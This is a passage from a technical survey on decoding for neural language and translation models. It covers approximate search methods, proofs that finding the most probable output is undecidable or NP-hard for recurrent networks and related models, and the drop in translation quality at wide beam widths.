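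Cho suggested running many greedy searches in parallel and adding random noise to the hidden vector of each. The noise at step t is proportional to 1/t, so it is strongest at the start of the sentence, where the choice of words is most uncertain. The method then computes each output's probability without noise and returns the most probable one. If one of the searches runs without noise, the result is at least as probable as that of ordinary greedy search. The searches do not need to exchange data until the end, so the method is easy to spread over many machines.

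Running 50 noisy searches raised the BLEU score from 16.66 to 18.03. Beam search of width 5 reached 18.56, found more probable translations on average, and used far fewer network evaluations. Adding noise to ten parallel beam searches of width 10 raised the score only from 18.59 to 18.78.

Hoang and colleagues replaced the choice between words with continuous optimization. They fixed a maximum length and gave each position weights over the whole vocabulary that add up to 1. The network's input at each position is then a weighted average of word vectors instead of the vector for a single word. The method can therefore calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the score, and improve all positions together over many rounds. Finally, it picks the word with the largest weight at each position.

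This method can combine a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one, which is difficult for beam search because the two models build their prefixes from opposite ends. But the continuous problem has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, so the result depends on the starting point and the size of the changes. Running beam search first was one way to get a good starting point. The final rounding to single words can also lower the score. Hoang and colleagues tested the method on small datasets, with about 44,000 and 194,000 training sentences.

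Gu and colleagues trained a small additional network to adjust the translation model's hidden vector before each greedy choice, leaving the translation model unchanged. A second network, needed only during training, learned to predict the quality of the finished translation and guided the training of the first. The adjustments added almost no computing time.

They trained 16 of these small networks, one for each combination of eight translation directions and two aims, a higher BLEU score or a higher probability per token. Each network improved the measure it was trained for, but those trained for BLEU often lowered the probability. The benefit was smaller when they added beam search, although some of the BLEU improvements remained statistically significant. Training was unstable until they gave less weight to cases that the second network predicted poorly.

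Wiseman and Rush kept beam search but changed how the model was trained. In standard training, the network continues only correct prefixes, but during decoding it also has to continue prefixes that contain its own mistakes. They therefore ran a beam search on each training sentence and compared the scores of the correct prefix and the lowest-ranked hypothesis in the beam. If the correct prefix was not ahead by at least 1, they adjusted the network to raise that prefix's score and lower the hypothesis's score, then restarted the search from the correct prefix. With this method, the scores no longer had to be probabilities.

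On a small German-to-English dataset, this raised the BLEU score from 22.53 to 23.83 with greedy search and from 24.03 to 26.36 with a beam width of 5. But the model could not learn this way from random initial weights, so it needed standard training first. The second stage was also slow, processing 1,458 tokens per second with a training beam width of 6, compared with 13,038 for standard training.

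## 2017 to 2018: the proof for recurrent networks

When researchers adopted beam search for neural text generation, they assumed that exact search was infeasible. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2018) proved this for recurrent networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. Kevin Knight, a co-author, had proved a hardness theorem for word-based translation in 1999, but that proof relied on free word order and a dictionary with overlapping entries. Recurrent networks have neither, so they required a different proof.

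### The network

Chen and colleagues chose a simple network of a kind common in language processing. It has one layer of hidden numbers, or neurons, and updates them after each token sₜ:

hₜ = σ(W · hₜ₋₁ + W′(sₜ))

W is a matrix of weights, and W′(sₜ) is a vector that depends only on the new token. The function σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. Auli and Gao's network uses tanh instead. All weights are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers).

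A second linear formula, E · hₜ + E′, gives each possible next token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = e^score(a) / ∑ e^score(b), summed over all tokens b

Softmax converts scores of 1 and −1 for two tokens into probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. It never gives a probability of exactly 0, so every string is possible.

This definition doesn't include a source sentence, but the neurons' starting values can represent one. Finding the best string is then the same as finding the most probable translation.

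### Networks that may never stop

Chen and colleagues call a network consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. A network can be inconsistent because it can assign some probability to writing forever. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, give an example with coin tosses. The first toss is heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, every later toss is heads and the sequence never ends. After tails, the sequence either ends or continues with another tails, each with probability 0.5. The probabilities of all finite sequences therefore add up to only 0.5.

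Softmax rules out the zero probabilities in this example, but the end mark's probability can still shrink so fast that the network may never write it. Chen and colleagues describe a network that can write only the token "a" or the end mark. At step t, counting from 0, "a" has a score of t + 1 and the end mark has a score of −(t + 1). The probability of ending is 0.119 at step 0, 0.018 at step 1 and 0.0025 at step 2. The finite strings have a total probability of about 0.14, so the probability that the network never stops is about 0.86.

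Training does not always prevent this. In another of their examples, the training data consist of the single string "a", and a two-layer network gives "a" and the end mark equal probability at each of the first two steps, so the string has probability 0.25. The gradient is zero at this point, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. But from the third step on, the end mark becomes less and less probable, and the network has a 0.15 probability of never stopping. Chen and colleagues left open whether the same can happen with one layer.

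### A network that simulates a computer

No algorithm can find the most probable string for every recurrent network, even with unlimited time. The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a finite table of rules and have unlimited memory. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt.

A recurrent network can imitate a Turing machine because a single neuron can hold a whole string. Suppose the tokens "a" and "b" stand for the digits 1 and 2, and a neuron triples its value at each step and adds the new digit. After "a", "b" and "b", its values are 1, 5 and 17. Every string produces a different number, so the neuron's value encodes the whole string. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, and that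 about 1,000 units are enough for a universal one.

Chen and colleagues use a version of this result in which each neuron cuts its value off at 0 and at 1. ReLU cuts off only at 0, so they replace each neuron with two and take the difference σ(v) − σ(v − 1). For v = 0.4 this gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and for v = 3 it gives 3 − 2 = 1.

The resulting network produces a signal of 1 at step T if the machine halts after T steps, and no signal if it never halts. Chen and colleagues connect this signal to the network that writes only "a". Soon after the signal, another neuron begins to add 3 to the end mark's score at every step. That score then rises by 2 per step while the score of "a" rises by 1, and the two are equal at step 3T + 5. The table gives the probabilities of some strings for a machine that never halts and for one that halts after two steps.

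| Length of the string | Machine never halts | Machine halts after 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 9 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.095 |
| 10 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.189 |
| 11 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.257 |
| 12 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.188 |

If the machine never halts, the most probable string is the empty one, with probability 0.119. If it halts, the string of 3T + 5 tokens has a probability of at least 0.25, whatever T is. (The paper prints this length as 3T − 5, a sign error.) A string with probability above 0.12 therefore exists only if the machine halts. An algorithm that found the most probable string of every network would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

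The same network is consistent exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether a given network is consistent. Chen and colleagues use similar constructions to show that no algorithm can decide whether two networks give every string the same probability, or find the smallest number of neurons needed to match a given network's probabilities.

These results depend on neurons that store numbers with unlimited precision. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs* (2018) points out that real networks lack both this precision and the unbounded computing time that the simulation needs. A network with 100 neurons of 16 bits each has at most about 10⁴⁸¹ different hidden vectors. In principle, an algorithm could treat each vector as a state and find the best string by dynamic programming, which would make the problem decidable, but there are far too many states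 for this method to work in practice.

### Consistent networks

If a network is known to be consistent, a simple procedure finds its most probable string. It lists strings from shortest to longest and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the strings listed so far have a total probability of 0.96, and the most probable of them has a probability of 0.05. The remaining strings share 0.04, so none of them can be more probable, and the procedure can stop. Because the total approaches 1, the remaining probability always falls below that of the most probable string found so far after finitely many steps.

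There is no general way to tell in advance how long this will take. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of a network's size gives an upper limit on the length of its best string. Such a function would make the halting problem solvable. Given a Turing machine, one could build the corresponding network, calculate the limit and run the machine for that many steps. A machine that halts after T steps gives a consistent network whose best string is longer than T, so a machine still running at the limit would never halt.

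A small network can have a very long best string even if it doesn't simulate a Turing machine. For example, a network can contain eight rings of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 neurons, each passing a single 1 from neuron to neuron at every step. The eight 1s return to their starting places together only after 9,699,690 steps. If the end mark becomes probable only from then on, a network with fewer than 100 neurons can have a best string of more than nine million tokens.

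### Decoding as integer programming

Outputs this long are not useful in translation, so Chen and colleagues also consider consistent networks with a limit on output length that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any string within this limit has a probability above a given threshold.

The paper's 2017 preprint proves this using 0–1 integer programming, the problem of deciding whether some choice of zeros and ones satisfies a list of linear constraints with whole-number coefficients. Germann and colleagues had turned decoding into an integer program in 2001. The preprint instead turns any 0–1 integer program into a network, so a fast exact decoder would solve the program quickly.

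Take two variables, x₁ and x₂, and two constraints:

- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1
- x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1

The network writes strings of zeros and ones, and the first two tokens are the values of x₁ and x₂. At each of the first two steps, it ends the string with probability 0.01 and writes 0 or 1 with probability 0.495 each. After two tokens, it ends the string with probability (c + 1)/4, where c is the number of constraints the string meets. With k constraints, this probability is (c + 1)/(k + 2).

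| String | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | Probability of ending | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | 0.75 | 0.495² × 0.75 = 0.184 |
| 00 | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.495² × 0.50 = 0.123 |
| 01 | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.495² × 0.50 = 0.123 |
| 11 | no | no | 0.25 | 0.495² × 0.25 = 0.061 |

Every shorter string has a probability of at most 0.01, and after the second token the probability of ending returns to 0.01, so longer strings are even less probable. The most probable string is 10, the only solution of the integer program. If no choice of values met both constraints, no string would have a probability above 0.123. Checking whether any string has a probability above 0.15 therefore shows whether the integer program has a solution.

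The more variables a program has, the smaller the probability of ending early must be. With 20 variables, each 20-bit string has a probability of about one in a million, and the empty string's probability must be lower than that.

### How the neurons store bits and test constraints

The preprint assumes that each variable has a neuron that holds its value but does not explain how the value gets there. The published paper loads the values with a shift register, a row of neurons in which the last one takes the newest bit and every other neuron copies its right-hand neighbour's previous value. With two neurons that start at 0, the row contains (0, 1) after the token 1 and (1, 0) after the next token, 0, so the neurons then hold x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

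To test a constraint, the network first needs it in the form v ≤ 0. The constraints in the example become

v₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0

v₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0

Two neurons per constraint then compute σ(1 − v) and σ(−v), and the network uses their difference. If v is 0 or negative, the difference is 1. If v is 1 or more, both neurons output 0, so the difference is 0. These are the only cases because v is always an integer.

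For the string 10, v₁ and v₂ are both 0, so both differences are 1 and c = 2. For 00, v₁ is −1 and v₂ is 1, so the first pair of neurons gives 2 − 1 = 1, the second gives 0 − 0 = 0, and c = 1. ReLU is essential here because a linear network could not turn the size of v into a yes or a no.

A one-layer network cannot do all of this in a single step, because each neuron depends only on the new token and the neurons' previous values. It needs extra steps to turn the count into a probability, and it must write a token at each step. A full construction therefore adds a few filler tokens after the variables. These tokens lower the probabilities of all the relevant strings by about the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

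### Logarithms and rounding

The preprint's proof has a technical gap because it requires irrational output scores, although the definition allows only rational weights. For example, to end with probability 0.75, the network must write each bit with probability 0.125. If the end mark's score is 0, softmax then requires a score of ln(0.125/0.75) ≈ −1.792 for each bit. The other cases also require irrational scores, approximately −0.693, 0.405 and 3.902.

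Close approximations are enough. Rounding the four scores to −1.79, −0.69, 0.41 and 3.90 gives probabilities of 0.184 for the string 10, 0.122 each for 00 and 01, and 0.061 for 11. The order is unchanged, and the threshold of 0.15 still separates the solution from the rest.

This works in general. An error of at most ε in each score changes a token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2ε). A string of n bits and an end mark has n + 1 such factors, so the ratio between two strings changes by a factor of at most e^(4ε(n+1)). A string that meets all k constraints is (k + 1)/k times as probable as one that misses a single constraint. The rounding is therefore harmless as long as

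4ε(n + 1) < ln(1 + 1/k)

For 100 variables and 200 constraints, five decimal places are enough. The number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the program's size, so the construction stays fast.

### The published proof

The published version avoids logarithms altogether. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about formulas made of clauses. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For a formula with m variables and k clauses, the network works as follows:

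1. A shift register of m neurons stores the latest m bits, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For each clause, one neuron counts how many of its three parts are true, and another computes the same count minus 1. Their difference is 1 if at least one part is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. One step later, another neuron adds up these differences and subtracts k − 1. The result is 1 if all k clauses are true, and 0 otherwise.
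4. One step after that, a "goal" neuron copies the result if the string is exactly m + 2 tokens long. Three other neurons keep track of the length.
5. While the goal neuron is 0, each bit has a score of m + 4 and the end mark has a score of −(m + 4). When it is 1, the signs are reversed.

All the weights are whole numbers. The last two tokens are filler that gives the network time to finish the calculation.

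For example, a formula that is true only if x₁ is true and x₂ is false has m = 2 and scores of 6 and −6. The strings 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011 begin with the solution, and each has a probability of about 0.0625. If the formula had no solution, the goal neuron would always be 0 and the network would end at each step with a probability of 0.000003, so no string could be more probable than that. The proof sets the threshold between the two cases at 3^−(m+4), which is about 0.0014 here.

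The published equation for the goal neuron contains a small error. As printed, the neuron can first turn on at step m + 3, one step late, and can also turn on at any later step. The theorem still holds, because a string above the threshold exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Adding one more counting neuron would restore the intended timing.

The neurons in this proof hold only whole numbers not much larger than the length of the string or the number of clauses, so the proof does not require the unlimited precision needed to simulate a Turing machine. In 2026, *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* gave a simpler proof for autoregressive models in general, in which all probabilities are rational.

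### Nearly the best string

Some NP-hard problems become easy if a nearly optimal answer is enough. The preprint also claims that finding the best string is APX-hard, which would limit how closely a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate it. APX is the class of optimization problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can always come within some constant factor of the best answer, such as half of it. Some of these problems have a polynomial-time algorithm for any accuracy chosen in advance, such as 99% or 99.9% of the best value, but this is impossible for an APX-hard problem unless P = NP.

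The argument uses the integer-programming example, where the probability of the best string is proportional to one plus the largest number of constraints that any choice of values can meet. A string whose probability is close to the best therefore gives values that meet close to the largest possible number of constraints. Finding such values is APX-hard because the problem includes making as many 3-SAT clauses true as possible, which is a standard APX-hard problem. Each clause can be written as a linear constraint. For example, "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" is the same as x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1.

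The published paper drops this claim and states only that the problem is NP-complete. But its construction implies an even stronger limit, which Chen and colleagues do not mention. In the two-variable example, the best string has a probability of 0.0625 if the formula has a solution and at most 0.000003 if it does not. The first number is about 20,000 times the second, and each additional variable multiplies this ratio by about 3.7, so with 20 variables it is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

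Suppose a fast algorithm always returned a string at least a thousandth as probable as the best one. If the formula had a solution, the returned string would be more probable than any string could be if the formula had none, so its probability would show whether a solution existed. The same argument works for any constant factor once the formula has enough variables. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an output within any constant factor of the best for all such networks. This makes the problem harder than the preprint's claim of APX-hardness suggests, since the preprint left open the possibility of a constant-factor algorithm.

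### One path for each string

Researchers already knew that finding the most probable string is NP-hard for probabilistic finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and move between them at random as they generate text. Unlike with recurrent networks, the difficulty arises because an automaton can often generate the same string along several paths through its states, so the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those paths.

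*Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) gives an example automaton with four states. From the first state, the automaton writes "b" with probability 0.1 and ends, or writes "a" with probability 0.9 and moves to the second state. In the second state, it writes "a" and either stays with probability 0.7 or moves to the third state with probability 0.3. The third state works the same way and leads to the fourth, where the string ends.

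The string "b" has only one path, which is the most probable of all paths, with probability 0.1. The string "aaaaa" has three paths with probability 0.0397 each, because the automaton can stay twice in the second state, twice in the third, or once in each. Their probabilities add up to 0.119, so "aaaaa" is the most probable string.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path, so here it returns "b". De la Higuera and Oncina tested 464 random automata that they had designed to be difficult. In 63% of them, the string with the most probable path was not the most probable string. On average, it ranked about ninth by probability, and in the worst case 277th.

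Udupa and Maji's result for exact decoding with the IBM models had a similar cause, since a translation in those models can have many alignments. If an automaton has only one path for each string, a shortest-path algorithm finds the best string quickly.

A recurrent network also has only one path for each string, because the tokens determine every hidden vector. Chen and colleagues therefore call their NP-completeness result "surprising". The problem is hard because the network can reach so many different hidden vectors. An automaton with one path per string has a fixed set of states, whereas the 3-SAT network can be in any of 2ᵐ states after m bits, and each may lead to a different ending.

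The two kinds of model also differ in how long a probable string can be. De la Higuera and Oncina proved that in an automaton with n states, a string of probability p has at most (n + 1)²/p tokens. With four states and a probability of 0.1, the limit is 250 tokens. The network that simulates a Turing machine has no such limit, since its most probable string has a probability of at least 0.25 however long the machine runs before it halts.

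Their exact algorithm for automata extends the most promising prefix first. Its running time is polynomial in 1/p, where p is the probability of the best string, so it is fast when that string is fairly probable. Part of the reason also applies to exact search with neural models. Once such a search has found a string of probability p, it only has to consider prefixes that are at least as probable. There are at most 1/p of these at each length, because their total probability cannot exceed 1.

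This limit does not help with the 3-SAT network, because the best string's probability is about 1/2^(m+2) and the search may have to consider as many prefixes as a full search would. Exact search can still finish on real translation models when their probabilities are less evenly spread.

### "Some justification" for beam search

Chen and colleagues conclude that their NP-completeness result provides "some justification" for using greedy search and beam search in practice. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds the most probable string for every recurrent network, so a fast decoder must make some errors or work only for certain networks. The cautious wording is appropriate because a worst-case proof does not establish whether trained models are among the hard cases.

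The result also gives no reason to prefer beam search to other approximate methods. On the networks in the published proof, beam search does little better than guessing. Suppose a formula has 20 variables and exactly one solution. All 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits have the same probability, and the network's next-token probabilities do not depend on the solution until after the two filler tokens. A beam of width 10 that breaks ties at random therefore keeps the solution only about once in 100,000 attempts.

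## 2018 to 2026: does the hardness reach transformers and trained models?

Chen and colleagues proved their theorem for recurrent networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, but later work cited it for a broader class of models. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022), for example, cites it as proof that finding the most probable values is NP-hard in general for neural sequence models. A transformer does not update a hidden vector from one token to the next, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

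In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (April 2026), François Pachet and Pierre Roy proved a theorem that does not assume a particular architecture. It covers every model that has a reasonably short description and whose next-token probabilities are fractions that a program can compute exactly in polynomial time.

### Random bits and a formula

The proof starts from SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. 3-SAT, which Chen and colleagues used, is a special case. For a formula with m variables, Pachet and Roy construct a model that generates text as follows:

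1. It writes m bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. These are the values of the variables, with 1 for true.
2. It checks the bits against the formula. If they make the formula true, it writes the end mark with probability 1.
3. Otherwise, it writes one of two filler tokens, b₀ or b₁, with probability 1/2 each, and then the end mark.

For example, the formula (v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁) is true only if v₁ is false and v₂ is true. The table leaves out the end marks.

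| First two tokens | v₁ or v₂ | not v₁ | Complete outputs | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | false | true | 00b₀, 00b₁ | 1/8 |
| 01 | true | true | 01 | 1/4 |
| 10 | true | false | 10b₀, 10b₁ | 1/8 |
| 11 | true | false | 11b₀, 11b₁ | 1/8 |

The most probable output is 01, the solution of the formula. If the formula had no solution, every output would have probability 1/8. We could therefore solve SAT by running an exact decoder and checking whether the first m bits of its output satisfy the formula, so MAP decoding for this class of models is NP-hard.

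As with Chen and colleagues' networks, nothing guides a search towards the solution. After two tokens, all four prefixes have probability 1/4, so if ties are broken at random, greedy search keeps 01 a quarter of the time and a beam of width 2 keeps it half the time. Exact search cannot abandon any of these prefixes until it finds the solution, because a failed output is only half as probable.

Unlike Chen and colleagues' construction, this one does not rule out a fast algorithm whose output is always at least half as probable as the best one, because a solution is only twice as probable as any other output. This factor would rise to 1,024 with a small change that Pachet and Roy do not make, which is to have the model write ten random bits instead of one filler token after a failed check.

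Pachet and Roy also prove that a yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-complete. Given a model, a length n and a threshold τ, the task is to decide whether some complete output of length n has a probability of at least τ. In the example, n is 3, counting the end mark, and τ is 1/4. One can check a proposed output by multiplying its n probabilities. This is quick only if n is not exponentially larger than the model's description, a condition the paper does not state.

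### Outputs that must meet a requirement

The same model shows that adding up probabilities is hard too. Let Z be the total probability of all outputs with exactly m + 1 tokens, including the end mark. These outputs are the solutions, each with probability 1/2ᵐ, so

Z = (number of solutions) / 2ᵐ

In the example, Z is 1/4, so the formula has one solution. For "v₁ or v₂" alone, Z would be 3/4, so there would be three solutions. Computing Z exactly is therefore #P-hard, because it gives the number of solutions.

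Such sums matter when a user wants outputs that meet a requirement, such as a line of exactly twelve syllables. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this means summing over about 4 × 10⁸⁵ possible beginnings. For a bigram model, dynamic programming would compute this probability quickly.

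To sample correctly under a requirement, a program must multiply each next-token probability by the chance that the finished output will meet the requirement if that token is chosen, then rescale the results. Suppose the formula is "v₁ or v₂" and the output must have three tokens. The outputs 01, 10 and 11 should each have probability 1/3, so the first bit should be 0 a third of the time. A program that uses the model's own probabilities and only blocks dead ends chooses 0 half the time. It therefore writes 01 half the time, and 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each, which is the kind of hidden bias mentioned in Pachet and Roy's title.

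Some requirements on the output are easy to meet exactly. If it must begin with certain words, the program starts from them. For a Markov model, dynamic programming can also handle requirements that take little memory to track, such as a syllable count. This shortcut isn't available for a general autoregressive model when the output must have a certain length or ending.

### Why sampling stays easy

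Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's next-token probabilities, which takes one run of the network per token (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026, *Reasoning with Sampling*). For Pachet and Roy's model, it takes m coin tosses and one check, but any particular solution comes up only once in 2ᵐ attempts on average. Sampling is easy because, unlike exact decoding, it doesn't have to rule out every output that might be more probable.

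Zhou and colleagues study distributions formed by raising the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With α = 1, this is ordinary sampling. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most probable output. In the two-variable example, 01 has a probability of 0.25 for α = 1, 0.40 for α = 2 and 0.994 for α = 10. The rescaling requires a sum over all outputs, which makes exact sampling intractable for long texts.

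Lowering the temperature, a common way to make sampling less random, takes much less computation because it raises each next-token probability to the power α separately. Zhou and colleagues show that the two methods can give very different distributions. In the example, lowering the temperature has no effect because the two equal probabilities stay equal, so 01 keeps its probability of 0.25.

Autoregressive models are easy to sample because they define a distribution over texts by next-token probabilities. Other distributions can be hard to sample from left to right. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses texts made of a number followed by its prime factors. A program can easily generate such a text by choosing the factors first and multiplying them. But if it must write the product first and can remember only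 what it has written, it then has to factor the product, and no known method can do this quickly for large numbers on an ordinary computer.

### What the proofs cover for transformers

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that standard autoregressive models compute each next-token probability in polynomial time. Transformers therefore meet Pachet and Roy's speed condition, but so do some models that possibly no transformer can match.

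According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers that answer without intermediate tokens inside TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates test whether enough of their inputs are 1. With enough intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, transformers can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. A shallow circuit can check a list of clauses, so the limit on a single step is probably not the main obstacle to extending the hardness result to transformers. A more serious obstacle is that softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and Pachet and Roy's model needs both.

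An earlier proof, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), does use softmax. It covers models in which each token is −1 or +1 and its score is a weighted sum of earlier tokens and their products. The proof starts from the max-cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

The model first assigns each vertex to one of two groups by writing −1 or +1 at random. The more edges run between the groups, the more likely the next token is to be +1. If it is +1, the last token is almost certainly +1 too. If it is −1, the last token is equally likely to be −1 or +1, which halves the output's probability. For a triangle, putting two vertices in one group and one in the other places two of the three edges between the groups, and the corresponding output has a probability of about 0.123.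 If all three vertices are in the same group, no output has a probability above 0.063. The most probable output therefore gives the division with the most edges between the groups. However, these models have no attention layers, so they are not transformers.

Proofs about actual transformers address related problems. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns any 3-SAT formula into a softmax transformer to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt makes a transformer give the desired answers with a sufficiently high probability. This problem differs from MAP decoding, which fixes the prompt and searches for the most probable output.

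*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts at least one string is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with exponential memory. The smallest equivalent finite automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer, so converting a transformer into an automaton in order to use dynamic programming is impractical. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one string is undecidable in general and still hard to decide when the input length is limited.

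Results about accepting strings do not automatically apply to text generators. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, show that two kinds of transformer can be equally powerful at accepting strings but differ in which probability distributions they can compute. No published hardness proof appears to cover MAP decoding for softmax transformers specifically.

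### One network and many prompts

Each of the decoding proofs builds a new model for every formula or graph. In practice, the network is fixed and only the prompt changes. Pachet and Roy do not discuss this case, but a single model in their class could read the formula from its prompt and then follow the same three steps, so decoding is NP-hard even for that one model.

Research on Turing machines suggests how a fixed transformer might do the same. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that one transformer of constant size can simulate any Turing machine described in its prompt if its context window is long enough. The window must grow with the memory that the machine uses. The transformer uses hardmax, a form of attention that gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions.

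*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) replaces hardmax with softmax, but multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length. It simulates counter machines, which can need exponentially many steps for a task that a Turing machine does quickly, so this result alone does not provide the short outputs that an NP-hardness proof needs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a faster simulation in which a hardmax transformer needs only about one token per step of the simulated machine. The transformer's size depends on the machine and grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

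Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, tested a trained network, Meta's Llama 4. With a single system prompt, it correctly carried out all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any Turing machine. An outer program repeatedly gave the model two symbols from a growing string and appended the model's answer to the string.

These results suggest a possible hardness proof in which a fixed transformer reads a formula from its prompt, writes random bits, writes out a check of whether they satisfy the formula, and ends early if they do. But in all four simulations the network always writes its top-scoring token, whereas MAP decoding depends on the probabilities of whole outputs.

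For a fixed softmax network, this plan fails. This is an inference from how softmax works, not a published theorem. A standard transformer rescales its final vector before computing the token scores, so with fixed weights the scores stay within fixed limits. Softmax then gives the end mark a probability of at least some fixed δ > 0 after every prefix, so the empty output also has a probability of at least δ. An output that begins with m random bits has a probability of at most 1/2ᵐ, which makes it less probable than the empty output once 1/2ᵐ is smaller than δ.

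An exact search can thus ignore all prefixes with a probability below δ, which leaves at most 1/δ prefixes of any given length. Each new token also multiplies a prefix's probability by at most 1 − δ, which limits the length to about ln(1/δ)/δ tokens. If δ is 0.001, the search has to consider at most about 7 million prefixes, however long the prompt is. Exact decoding for one such network therefore takes polynomial time, but it may still be slow in practice. If δ is 10⁻¹², the limit is about 3 × 10²⁵ prefixes.

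The hardness proofs avoid this limit in different ways. In Pachet and Roy's model, the end mark has probability 0 for the first m steps. In Chen and colleagues' networks, the scores grow with the number of variables. The limit also disappears if a decoder forbids the end mark before a certain length or compares only outputs of a given length. Decoding with a fixed transformer could then be NP-hard, but a proof would have to show that softmax's small errors do not add up over a long output.

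### Easy cases and trained models

The difficulty of decoding also depends on how probable the mode is. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy search always finds the mode when its probability is above 1/2. A product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors, so every token in such a mode has a next-token probability above 1/2 and is the greedy choice.

A similar argument, which they do not give, works for beam search. Suppose the beam always holds the k most probable hypotheses, finished or not. At any step, at most k hypotheses can have a probability above 1/(k + 1), so the search cannot lose a mode whose probability is above that limit. In the earlier example, where the first tokens had probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, a beam of width 2 missed a mode with probability 0.30, just below the limit of 1/3.

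Sampling can also find the mode if it is fairly probable. If the mode has probability 0.01, it appears at least once among 500 samples with probability 0.993, and a program can pick it out by its score. Neither method helps with Pachet and Roy's model, whose mode has probability only 1/2ᵐ.

Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, compared the worst case with trained models on a related problem. A language model can produce the same text from different tokens, so "Tokens" can be split into "Tok" and "ens", or "Tok", "en" and "s". They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any split of a given text has a probability above a threshold, and #P-hard to add up the probabilities of all its splits.

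In the trained models that Geh and colleagues tested, however, the standard division was usually the most probable one for texts short enough to search. Llama 2 can divide "Tokens" in 52 ways, but it gives nearly all the probability to the standard one. One exception was "tongueless", where Gemma gave the standard division a probability of 0.474 and the simpler division into "tongue" and "less" 0.518. For longer texts, the search could not finish within its one-hour limit, so they could not tell whether the standard division was still the most probable.

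Finding the most probable output may be similarly easy for many trained models and prompts. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) describes the hope that approximate search will perform well on real problems rather than on worst-case inputs. The hardness proofs neither support nor refute this hope. They also do not limit how far the output of beam search may fall short of the most probable output, which can only be measured by testing trained models.

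## 2017 to 2023: exact search shows what the most probable output is

In phrase-based translation, a wider beam usually found higher-scoring derivations and produced translations that were at least as good. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested whether this also held for neural systems by varying the beam width of University of Edinburgh systems for eight language pairs. Wider beams again found more probable translations, but for almost every pair the BLEU score peaked and then fell as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian).

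Translation scores fell at large beam widths mainly because wider beams returned shorter translations. Length normalisation raised the peak score for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but scores still fell at larger widths.

*Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* (Sountsov and Sarawagi, 2016) had already reported that wider beams reduced accuracy in a system that suggested chat replies. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) also found that very large beams produced worse translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* gave the effect its usual name.

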